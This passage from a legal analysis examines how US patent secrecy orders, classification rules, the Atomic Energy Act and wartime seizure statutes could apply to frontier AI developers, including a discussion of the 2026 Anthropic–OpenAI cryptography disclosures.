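A developer under a secrecy order could claim compensation for damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention that resulted from its patent application. The developer could file once the Patent Office says it would grant a patent but for the order. The agency that asked for secrecy may settle. If it does not, it may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the developer can sue for more in the Court of Federal Claims or a federal district court. The developer can instead wait until the patent issues and sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

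By 1980, few inventors had received compensation for secrecy orders, and the House Committee on Government Operations called their right to it "more illusory than real". The committee learned of 29 claims made to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the department's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued.

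Large companies did better. In 1961 International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus yearly license fees. General Electric settled a similar case in 1977 for $400,000 and sold the government a license for another $875,000. Both companies' payments also covered infringement of the patents after the orders had ended, so they are weak evidence of the price of secrecy alone. The physicist Otto Halpern, who invented a coating that hides objects from radar, won a ruling in 1958 that a court could hear his claim in secret if there was no serious risk of exposing military information, and he later settled for $305,000.

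The main obstacle to compensation is proving a loss. Defense agencies have argued that an inventor loses nothing when the government is the only possible customer and does not use the invention. This argument has some merit because many patents earn nothing. But a secrecy order stops the owner from finding customers whose offers would show what the invention is worth. The inventor David Pelton Moore told the committee that a 1956 order had ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing his explosive.

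A more recent case shows how hard it is to challenge the secrecy itself. The Damnjanović family applied in 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the government imposed a secrecy order in 2009. The Air Force denied their claim for compensation and renewed the order in November 2013, according to Breaking Silence Press' *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026). The family sued, arguing among other things that the order violated the First Amendment. The government lifted the order before a federal judge in Michigan ruled in 2015, and the judge held that the family could no longer bring the First Amendment challenge because the restriction was in the past.

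Nestor calls this a Catch-22. While an order is in force, the government can try to block the case by claiming it would expose state secrets. Once the order ends, the inventor has no continuing injury for the judge to remedy. Nestor thinks that the Act as a whole may survive a First Amendment challenge, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a prior restraint, but that a particular private inventor could have a strong case.

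### Methods a developer does not patent

The government could not issue a secrecy order for most of what a frontier developer wants to protect, because Section 181 applies only to an invention disclosed in a patent application. A developer has no reason to put its weights in one, and it can keep a training method as a trade secret. A developer that expected a secrecy order could stop filing. It would give up the right to stop a rival that later worked out the same method independently, but that may matter little in a field where methods soon go out of date.

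A developer could also publish its method in a research paper before applying for a patent. US law lets inventors file up to a year after their own disclosure, so anyone could have read the method by the time an examiner screened the application. But the developer might lose patent rights in China and parts of Europe, where the rules on earlier disclosure are stricter.

A company that makes an invention in the United States needs a license to apply for a patent abroad until six months after it has applied at home. According to *Foreign Filing Licenses*, part of the USPTO's manual, this requirement also covers inventions with no American application. For those inventions, the company must send the office a copy of the material, which defense agencies may inspect. A company that files abroad without a license can lose its American patent, and doing so willfully carries the same penalties as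 breaking a secrecy order.

The office could therefore stop a developer from filing only in Europe to avoid American screening. But refusing a license blocks only the foreign patent application. Section 181 refers throughout to an "application for patent", so the developer could argue that the government cannot impose a secrecy order on the basis of a license request, and that the developer may still keep the method as a trade secret or publish it, subject to export controls.

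### Using a secret method in a public product

If the developer did file and receive an order, it could probably keep using the method. The law penalizes publishing or disclosing the invention, or "material information" about it, but does not forbid using it or selling what it produces. A Navy lawyer drew the same distinction in 1950. He testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's ship paint and defy them to work out the formula in a reasonable time. He said a patent application for the paint would still deserve an order because it "tells the complete story".

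A model that customers use remotely is like the paint, because its answers do not normally reveal how the developer trained it. The government would have a better argument if outsiders could learn the method by studying the product. In the 1960s the Air Force classified the radar-absorbing tiles it used, apparently because laboratory tests could have revealed how they worked. Publishing a model's weights and training code would disclose much more than selling access to its answers.

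Company lawyers might still advise caution. *When the Government Takes and Hides your Invention*, a video on the Act, points out that an order does not make clear which parts of an application are secret. The company would also need permission to explain the method to new engineers or a cloud provider, unless its permit already covered them. An order could therefore slow research even if the product stayed on sale.

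The criminal penalty applies to anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention, including employees, business partners and engineers who later leave for a competitor. It does not apply to a rival that discovers the same method and does not know of the order. The government could notify that rival, but the rival would have a good argument that an order on someone else's application cannot bar it from disclosing its own research.

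### What Congress would have to change

To extend secrecy orders to inventions that nobody has tried to patent, Congress would have to remove the requirement for a patent application and define the AI methods it wanted to keep secret. It would also have to require developers to report those methods, since officials cannot screen methods they haven't seen. The government could already demand some of that information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Congress would also need to write a new test for compensation, because the current right covers only inventions that the Patent Office would otherwise patent.

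Such a law would be harder to defend under the First Amendment, because the government could no longer argue that the person came to it voluntarily, asked for an exclusive right and may claim payment if secrecy causes a loss. None of this applies to a researcher who only wants to publish. In 1980 a Justice Department lawyer, H. Miles Foy, told the House committee that a properly drafted criminal statute could forbid private disclosures that were dangerous enough. Without a statute or an extraordinary danger, he said, the government "may have no remedy at all" against a stranger. Congress has passed such a statute for nuclear weapons information, which is secret no matter who produces it.

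## Nuclear secrecy law and the classification of private research

The US government can classify privately produced information about nuclear weapons, but on almost every other subject it can classify only information that it owns or that someone produced for it. A frontier developer that trains a model with its own money is therefore mostly outside the classification system until it takes on government work.

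### What an official can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the current classification rules. An authorized official may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret after identifying the damage its release could reasonably do to national security. The permitted subjects include cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific matters related to national security, so they would easily cover a model that is good at breaking into computers.

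The order protects the developer by allowing officials to classify only information that the government owns, produced, had produced, or controls. It defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. No agency originated the weights of a commercial model, so export rules would not give the Commerce Department this kind of control over them, though a government lawyer might argue that they do. An official who classified the weights as Top Secret would exceed the order, and the classification would not bind the company's engineers.

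The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it. ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* describes the order as the source of the classification rules. A president could replace the order without Congress and drop the ownership test, but that would probably achieve little, because an executive order directs federal officials, and under *Youngstown* the president would still need a statute or a constitutional power to impose secrecy on a private company.

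### Contracts and clearances

A developer can become subject to classification rules by signing a classified contract. An agency first sponsors it for a facility clearance, and investigators examine its owners, senior managers and any foreign influence over it. The company then signs a security agreement, and each contract comes with a list of what is classified. Employees who will see classified information need personal clearances and must sign lifelong nondisclosure agreements.

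If the Pentagon pays a developer to train a version of its model on intelligence reports, an agency can classify the resulting weights, because the company produced them for the government and they might reveal what was in the reports. That power would not cover the version sold to the public, even if the same engineers built both.

Under the federal government's rules for contractors, in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, information that a contractor develops independently can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor has seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Officials could meet the second condition by buying a discovery from the developer, or perhaps by taking it through eminent domain, and then classify it.

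The first condition could also cause trouble for a developer with many government customers. If a cleared engineer learns from a classified briefing which flaws an agency worries about, and later trains the commercial model to find such flaws, the agency could say the new model incorporates its secrets. The company could challenge the classification through internal channels and appeal to a panel of senior officials. Ending the contract would prevent new obligations but would not release anyone from existing ones.

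### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who owns the data. The category covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

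The Energy Department reads this definition to mean that such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a physicist working alone at home. Lawyers call this the "born secret" reading, and the words "all data" strongly support it. The narrower reading is that Congress had the government's own program in mind, because nobody else in the country had one when Congress first wrote the definition in 1946.

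An Australian company privately developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. In 2001 the department applied the broad reading to parts of it, and no court ruled on whether the department could do so. SILEX is the closest existing model for classifying a private company's technology, though uranium enrichment clearly falls within a subject that Congress named.

Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The maximum rises to life imprisonment if the person intends either result. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure, if the department judges that someone is about to violate the Act. The government has sought such an injunction against a publisher once.

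### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had read unclassified literature, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry, and had worked out how a fission explosion sets off the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb. He wanted to show that secrecy protected officials from public debate more than it protected the country.

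According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the Energy Department offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. The government sued, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. Later that month he replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction.

The magazine argued that Morland had used only public material. Its experts swore that many competent scientists could reach the same result from published documents and ordinary reasoning. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reports that the main idea took up just eleven lines of the manuscript. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous once someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them.

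In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren accepted that an individual could not build a hydrogen bomb at home. But he could not find some of the magazine article's ideas in public sources, and he thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid years of failed experiments. He saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren then had to address two Supreme Court decisions that make prior restraints very hard to justify. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) allowed them only in a few extreme cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the history was about past events and no statute had authorized an injunction. In the case before him, a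 statute did authorize one, and he compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime.

Much of Warren's reasoning was about the consequences of a wrong ruling. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In that event, he wrote in a passage that Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* also quotes, the right to publish would be worth nothing. The weakness of this argument is that it has no obvious limit. A government lawyer can describe a small chance of an enormous disaster in many fields, including AI, and a judge who weighs the two errors as Warren did would nearly always rule for the government.

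The magazine appealed, and the appeals court in Chicago heard arguments that September. Days later, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher in California, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days.

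Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether Restricted Data can include what a private person works out from public sources, or whether the injunction was constitutional. Warren's opinion binds no other judge. A developer could point out that the secret came out anyway and the predicted disaster did not follow. The government could answer that it won the only ruling on these questions, and that the judge made it reluctantly.

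### A model that could describe a weapon

Morland combined scattered public facts into something the government considered secret, and a language model trained on a large library might do the same. The Institute for Law & AI bases a possible licensing scheme on the risk that an advanced model might infer Restricted Data, even if nobody designed it to. The Energy Department already has a permit system for access to Restricted Data, in part 725 of its regulations. It could issue a rule declaring that any model that fails certain safety tests is likely to produce such data and so needs a permit. The attorney general could then seek an injunction against a developer that released such a model without one.

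The first step is plausible, because a working weapon design that a model gives a user fits the wording of the definition, and under the "born secret" reading it doesn't matter that software wrote it. The rest is harder to defend. The permit rules exist for people who want access to secret nuclear data for civilian work, and a chatbot company has not asked for that access. A rule about what a model might produce would also cover a great many unrelated conversations in order to prevent a few about nuclear weapons.

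The Institute itself raises two objections. A court might find that the scheme, or the Act's secrecy rules as a whole, violates the First Amendment as a prior restraint. The government might also struggle to show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the United States. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about nuclear weapons has a good argument that it had no such reason. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had built a filter for nuclear weapons questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile.

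A developer would be in a much weaker position if government testers showed it a prompt that reliably extracts a weapon design and it decided to release the model anyway. It would then have the "reason to believe" that the Act requires, and a judge could forbid the release until the company fixed the problem. The injunction could cover only nuclear information. The Act does not give the government control over the model's hacking or biology capabilities, and the department cannot add those subjects to a definition that Congress wrote.

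If the model's weights themselves contained Restricted Data, the government could claim more authority, and every copy sent to a cloud company might be a disclosure. But nobody can read a bomb design directly from the weights, and the same argument would apply to a good physics library. The argument would be strongest for a model deliberately trained on weapons documents.

### An AI law on the nuclear pattern

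The government would need a new statute to get broader powers of this kind, and Congress could model it on either of two nuclear precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a government monopoly under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The 1954 Act, which is still the basic law, let private companies build and own reactors under license.

| Nuclear rule | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
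| The Commission owned all fissionable material from 1946 and nearly all the plants that made it | Federal ownership of the most dangerous weights, or of the largest groups of chips |
| Since 1954 companies have needed a license to own and run a reactor | A license to train, store or release a frontier model |
| Weapons data is secret whoever produces it | A secret category for certain training methods or findings |
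| Nobody can patent an invention useful only in atomic weapons, and inventors must report some other nuclear discoveries | A ban on some AI patents, with a duty to report new methods |
| Investigators must clear people before they see Restricted Data | Background checks for staff who handle weights |
| The government can retake material and operate a licensed plant | A power to take back weights and run a data center |

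The recapture power would matter most to a government that wanted to take over a developer. Under section 108 of the 1954 Act, once Congress, and not just the president, declares a war or a national emergency, the regulator may suspend licenses, enter a plant, retake the nuclear material and order the plant to operate. Another section applies in peacetime after the regulator revokes a license, and it lets the regulator act before holding a hearing in cases of extreme importance to security or public safety. The owner can claim just compensation under both sections. An AI version would give the government direct power over the running of models, which it now has to piece together from laws on telegraphs and trade.

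State ownership would be the hardest part of the 1946 Act to copy. The government already held almost all fissionable material in 1946, and the Act promised compensation for the rest. Frontier developers have private investors who would expect to be paid for what they lost. Uranium is also easier to track than a file that can be copied, because inspectors can weigh it and notice when some is missing. Chips are a better counterpart to uranium, since a frontier training run needs very many of them in a few large buildings.

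The 1946 monopoly kept private companies out of nuclear power for eight years, and its secrecy rules ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Congress loosened the monopoly and the secrecy rules in 1954, partly to attract private investment, and allowed private ownership of reactor fuel in 1964. An AI law with similar secrecy rules could block work with allied governments, and a "born secret" category for training methods would also restrict research in university computer science departments.

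### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The proposal closest to a takeover came in September 2025 from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would bar developers from deploying them unless they take part in the testing. It would also have the department prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization, but the bill itself would not transfer any company to the government.

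The ATOMIC Act, a July 2026 bill, would set up a seven-year program in which the department's national laboratories test models for nuclear risks, with a first report to Congress after a year. It would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that developers could also qualify based on the computing power used in training.

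The bill lists "the generation of restricted data" among the events that would count as an AI nuclear incident. Its drafters evidently think a model can produce such data, which supports the first step of the Institute for Law & AI's argument. But they proposed a testing program rather than a permit requirement. An aide to Rep. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, told the Deseret News (in an article carried by KSL) that the bill is "not putting guardrails" on AI and that Congress can discuss those later.

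Three bills under consideration in December 2026 go further toward licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like the 1954 law, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford add that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that, as of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework on which that practice rests.

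Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear safety. It would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with its nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Examiners would work inside the companies, much as inspectors do at power plants. The rationale is that developers now decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous, and have a financial interest in the answer. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher likewise argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the security of these companies should not be a private business decision.

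Critics of the nuclear comparison can still doubt that a government can keep AI knowledge secret, a disagreement that was hypothetical until late 2026. Building a bomb takes rare material as well as knowledge, but a mathematical method can spread by email, and a foreign laboratory may discover it independently.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the government and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

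The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), a notice from three agencies had found no immediate and widespread threat, but one from the NSA alone had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

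Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December findings do, which gives a responsible company a reason to withhold them whether or not the law requires it.

The NSA also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who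 would enforce them.

Accounts differ on whether the government made a request, which a company may turn down, or issued an order, which needs a legal basis. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration asked the companies to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive and says the agency's legal authority for it is unclear.

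### Laws that might have compelled the silence

Ordinary classification would not have been enough. The companies found the weaknesses in their own testing, and nothing in their statement suggests that they did the work for an agency. Officials can classify their own analysis of the findings, including a list of the government systems at risk. A company employee with a clearance who received that list would have to keep it secret, but the government would still not own what the employee already knew about the mathematics.

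The government's best statute may be section 798 of title 18, an espionage law that punishes disclosing classified information about the codes and ciphers of the United States with up to ten years in prison. It defines classified information as anything an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, regardless of who owns it. Federal agencies use many of the same public ciphers as everyone else, so the NSA could designate the companies' findings about those ciphers and warn the companies not to publish.

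The companies would reply that a designation has to be lawful, and that the executive order allows officials to classify only the government's information. They could add that Congress wrote section 798 to punish leaks about government codes and codebreaking. Under the NSA's reading, the agency could forbid a professor from publishing a flaw in a public standard that the professor had found while working independently. A court would probably want clearer statutory language before accepting that reading, especially since violations carry a criminal penalty.

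The Atomic Energy Act does not apply, because a flaw in a cipher is not nuclear data. A secrecy order would require a patent application, and the companies had no need to file one. Export controls could keep unpublished methods from foreign staff, but they mostly exclude published research. The encryption cases of the 1990s would also give the companies a First Amendment defense against these controls.

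The government could also have asked a court for an injunction without relying on a particular statute. Under the test that two justices proposed in the Pentagon Papers case, it would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A working attack on ciphers in daily use might meet that test more easily than most secrets would. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027, and most organizations are likely to be slower. The companies could cite the official finding of no immediate and widespread threat, and argue that users can protect themselves only if researchers keep looking for flaws. No existing law clearly gave the government power to compel the silence, and its best chance would have been an injunction limited to the attack method.

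Such an injunction would not justify a general halt to research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's role, saying that officials are entitled to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work instead. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and outside experts also insist the controls would harm national security. Their argument about lost time is strong. One of Reuters' sources put the delay for Anthropic at nearly two months and said that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The argument is weaker when the controls cover a single attack method, because even a short delay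 gives defenders time to replace a cipher.

After disputes in 1978 over a cipher device and a voice scrambler, a group of academics and officials met to consider how the NSA might review private research on cryptography. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily submit their papers for review before publication. George Davida, a member of the group and the inventor of the cipher device, dissented.

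Clearances would make a voluntary arrangement much harder to leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. He had published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so, and he had to hand over his earnings from it even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information. An AI researcher who accepted a clearance to keep working on cryptography could face similar claims years later, under an agreement that no statute required.

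## Wartime statutes for placing orders and seizing plants

Three older statutes let the government make a developer produce something, which the secrecy laws do not. Each also lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses. All three would stay in force even if Congress let the Defense Production Act (DPA) expire.

### The laws still in force

Of the three statutes, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, would be the most useful to the government because it applies in peacetime (full text in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*). The industrial mobilization law, formerly 10 U.S.C. 2538, is now 10 U.S.C. 4882, according to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, and a copy of the Code checked in July 2026 still includes it. The oldest is a naval procurement law, still in the Code as 50 U.S.C. 82, that Congress passed in March 1917, a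 month before it declared war on Germany.

| | Section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | 10 U.S.C. 4882 | 50 U.S.C. 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president finds that prompt delivery serves national security | War or imminent war | War |
| Who must accept orders | Anyone operating a plant, mine or other facility that makes the goods or could readily convert to making them | Any person or organized manufacturing industry | Any person who usually makes the goods or could make them |
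| What the government can order | "Articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, or for the atomic energy program | "Necessary products or materials" | Ships, aircraft and "war material" |
| Price | Negotiated, or fair and just compensation if talks fail | A reasonable price, which the department head decides | A reasonable price, which the president decides |
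| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, for willful refusal or failure | Three years in prison and a fine | None in the section |
| Possession | After the company refuses or fails to fill the order | After the company refuses | After a refusal, or without any order at all |

President George H. W. Bush delegated most of the ordering power in January 1991, a week before the Gulf War began. Under Executive Order 12742, the commerce secretary places section 18 orders for most industrial goods once the defense secretary has determined that the armed forces need prompt delivery. Bush did not delegate the power to seize a plant, so a president would have to sign a seizure order personally.

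His executive order also applies the DPA's regulations to these statutes "where appropriate". A developer whose usage policy counts as a regular term of sale could therefore argue that rejecting an order as those regulations allow is not a refusal under section 18. The government would answer that section 18 itself has no exception for a supplier's terms.

If an order under section 18 requires payments of more than $25 million, the president must notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses and wait 60 days, not counting longer recesses. Congress also gave either house the power to block the order by resolution. That veto is almost certainly invalid since *INS v. Chadha*, but the notice and waiting requirements probably still apply. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, and an order of that size would have to wait. An official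 who wanted to avoid the delay would try to keep the price under the limit, which might be possible for a copy of a finished model.

### Seizures in the Second World War

*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman 2020) counts more than four dozen times during the war when the government seized a company in a labor dispute. In most cases, a strike prompted the seizure and the owners offered little resistance.

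One of the first seizures was at North American Aviation, which made military aircraft at Inglewood, near Los Angeles. Its workers went on strike in June 1941 while a federal board was still mediating. On June 9, Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8773*, told the secretary of war to take possession of the plant and run it "through such person or persons as he may designate". The plant was to keep filling its aircraft contracts, and the secretary would settle the company's compensation later.

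Soldiers marched through the strikers that day and secured the plant. The Army colonel in command telegraphed that the strike was "broken wide open" (Papers Past, *Army Takes Over Plant*). In a hostile report for a socialist newspaper, *Army Keeps Its Bayonets Poised at North American*, Wilson (1941) put the force at more than 3,000 men and complained that the colonel had full control of hiring and firing. Production was back to normal by June 12, and the troops left soon after the workers approved a new contract on July 1 (*FDR forced to send in military during 1941 North American Aviation strike*).

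Managers at seized plants often kept their jobs under an officer's supervision. In one of his later orders, Roosevelt told the Army to let them carry on "to the maximum degree possible". According to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*, a lieutenant colonel was in charge of a Cleveland engine-parts company for two months, until the Army judged that the two sides could work together again.

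After S.A. Woods, a Boston manufacturer, refused to accept a National War Labor Board ruling in August 1942, the Army put a cordon around the plant, began an audit and sent a major to take over from the company's president (HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*).

The best-known case of resistance is Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with about 70,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the Board, and workers in Chicago went on strike in April 1944. Roosevelt ordered the commerce secretary to take over the company's Chicago operations. When Avery would not leave his office, Attorney General Francis Biddle had soldiers carry him out of the building, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the removal.

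Removing Avery achieved little, because he still managed most of the company by telephone. About 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, and the government gave the properties back in less than two weeks. Roosevelt (1944) had promised in *Executive Order 9438* to return them within 60 days of restoring normal efficiency. Avery did not change his position, and after another strike that December, the Army took over the company's operations in nine cities.

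This time the government asked a court to confirm that it had acted lawfully. It relied on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which covered any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to manufacture, produce or mine things useful to the war. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, Sullivan (1945) ruled against the government in January 1945, reasoning that a business that sells goods does not produce them. The appeals court reversed him, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. Writing for the appeals court, Evans (1945) noted that the company had stated in 35,466 applications for priority supplies that it needed the goods for the war effort.

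The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, after the war had ended, and the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling as moot in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (1945). Biddle had used the priority applications to argue that Ward could not call itself essential when it wanted scarce materials and inessential when the government wanted its cooperation. The government could still make the same argument against a frontier AI developer that had asked for help with power or chips on national security grounds.

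### Why Truman did not use section 18

Section 18 was already law when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. The government admitted in the U.S. Supreme Court that it had not met the conditions of either seizure statute then in force. It called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Section 18 did not apply because, as Justice Harold Burton pointed out, nobody had placed any section 18 orders with the steel companies, so they had not failed to fill one.

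The statute also did not suit Truman's aim of keeping the whole industry running. In a June 10 speech, he told Congress that the country needed steel for freight cars, power equipment and oil production as well as for weapons (Truman Library, 1952). Section 18 would have covered only the military's share. Truman asked for a new seizure law, but the Senate rejected the proposal 47 to 32.

Justice Clark observed that section 18 of the Selective Service Act applies when a producer "refuses or fails" to fill an order, so Truman could have used it to seize a mill that missed a delivery because of a strike. The strike ended that summer after Truman threatened to use the Act, according to The Delaware Gazette. An official who wanted to use section 18 against an AI developer would need to place an order first, because the seizure power depends on it.

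### A data center as a plant

A data center probably counts as an "other facility" under section 18, a broader term than "plant". It must also be capable of producing the goods ordered. The Ward litigation depended on the same requirement, and Sullivan's opinion offers some support to both sides. One dictionary he quoted defined "produce" as "to bring into existence", which is a fair description of training a model. But a data center that only runs a finished model for customers looks more like Ward's warehouse, because it distributes something the developer made elsewhere. Section 18 weakens that comparison by covering a facility that is "producing or furnishing" the goods.

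Section 4882 is harder to apply to an AI developer. It allows the president to seize only a plant that can "manufacture" arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or that could readily become one, and people do not usually describe developing software as manufacturing.

The 1917 law has the broadest definition of a "factory", which includes a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". A government lawyer would argue that this covers a data center because computers process data. The company would reply that "process" follows three kinds of physical work, so Congress meant an industrial process such as tanning or smelting. If the government won that argument during a war, it could requisition the data center without first placing an order.

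These powers are harder to apply to AI developers because developers rent much of their computing power. Section 18 lets the president take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. A developer operating in a Microsoft or Amazon data center could argue that the building is not its facility. The government could send the order to the cloud company instead, but that company could truthfully answer that it does not produce the model.

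### Weights and access as goods

Even if a data center is a facility, the government can order only "articles or materials" under section 18, and Congress defined neither word. In 1948 people would have understood both to mean physical things. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that "articles" in a tariff law means material things and does not include digital files sent over the internet. That ruling does not control the meaning of section 18, but a developer would cite it.

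The developer could also compare section 18 with the DPA, which defines "materials" to include technical information. An older text of the DPA's definitions in Chan Robles' *General Provisions* separately mentions services and "critical technology". Congress has rewritten those definitions several times but has not added similar ones to section 18. It did write a special clause into section 18 for the steel industry, but there is none for computing power. The steel clause, section 18(h), lets the president make producers set aside part of their output for companies with military orders, and Truman (1948) cited it in a letter about a steel program a week after signing the Act.

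The government's best answer is to order something physical, such as storage drives containing the weights or a server with the model installed. The armed forces buy missiles and aircraft full of software, and nobody doubts that those are articles. The company would object that the government really wants the file, not a drive worth a few hundred dollars. A court might still accept the order, because the *ClearCorrect* ruling was about transmitted data, not goods with data on them.

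The government would have a weaker case for ordering remote access, because access is a service. Section 4882 might cover it a little more easily, since the section refers to "products" and companies commonly call their models products. But if that word let the president order any service, Congress would have had no reason to add services to the DPA.

The government could more easily use these statutes than the DPA to order a retrained model. DPA regulations let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply, whereas section 18 covers goods a facility is "capable of producing", and section 4882 covers goods of a type the company is capable of producing. A developer that can train a model with refusals can presumably train one without them. If weights on a drive are an article, the Pentagon could order a military version that the company has never sold. The developer could still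 raise its First Amendment objection.

### Goods for the armed forces alone

Section 18 also requires that Congress have authorized buying the goods "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", unless they are for the atomic energy program. The phrase more naturally describes the purchase than the product, so a copy of a commercial model that only the armed forces would use could qualify if it were bought from a defense budget that covers such goods. A stricter reading would exclude any model that civilians also use, but that seems too narrow, since the military has always bought boots and trucks that civilians can also buy.

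The limit still prevents the government from using section 18 to obtain a model for the FBI, or for civilian officials who want to test its safety. The government also could not use it to order a developer to protect its weights better or stop releasing them, because neither is a delivery of goods.

As under the DPA, the government could shut down a developer's service only indirectly. The president decides how much precedence a section 18 order has over all others, and a big enough military order might take up every chip a developer has. Customers would lose the service while the company filled the order. If the military had no real need for that much work, the company could argue that the order was a pretext for closing the service, and it would have a good chance of winning.

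### War and imminent war

Sections 4882 and 82 do not require that the goods be exclusively for the armed forces, but a national emergency declaration would not activate them. Section 82 applies only in a "time of war", and courts have not settled whether that means a war Congress has declared. The highest military court held in 1953 that the fighting in Korea counted as a time of war under military law. In 1970 it held that Vietnam did not count for court-martialing civilians, because Congress had not declared war. A developer would rely on the later decision.

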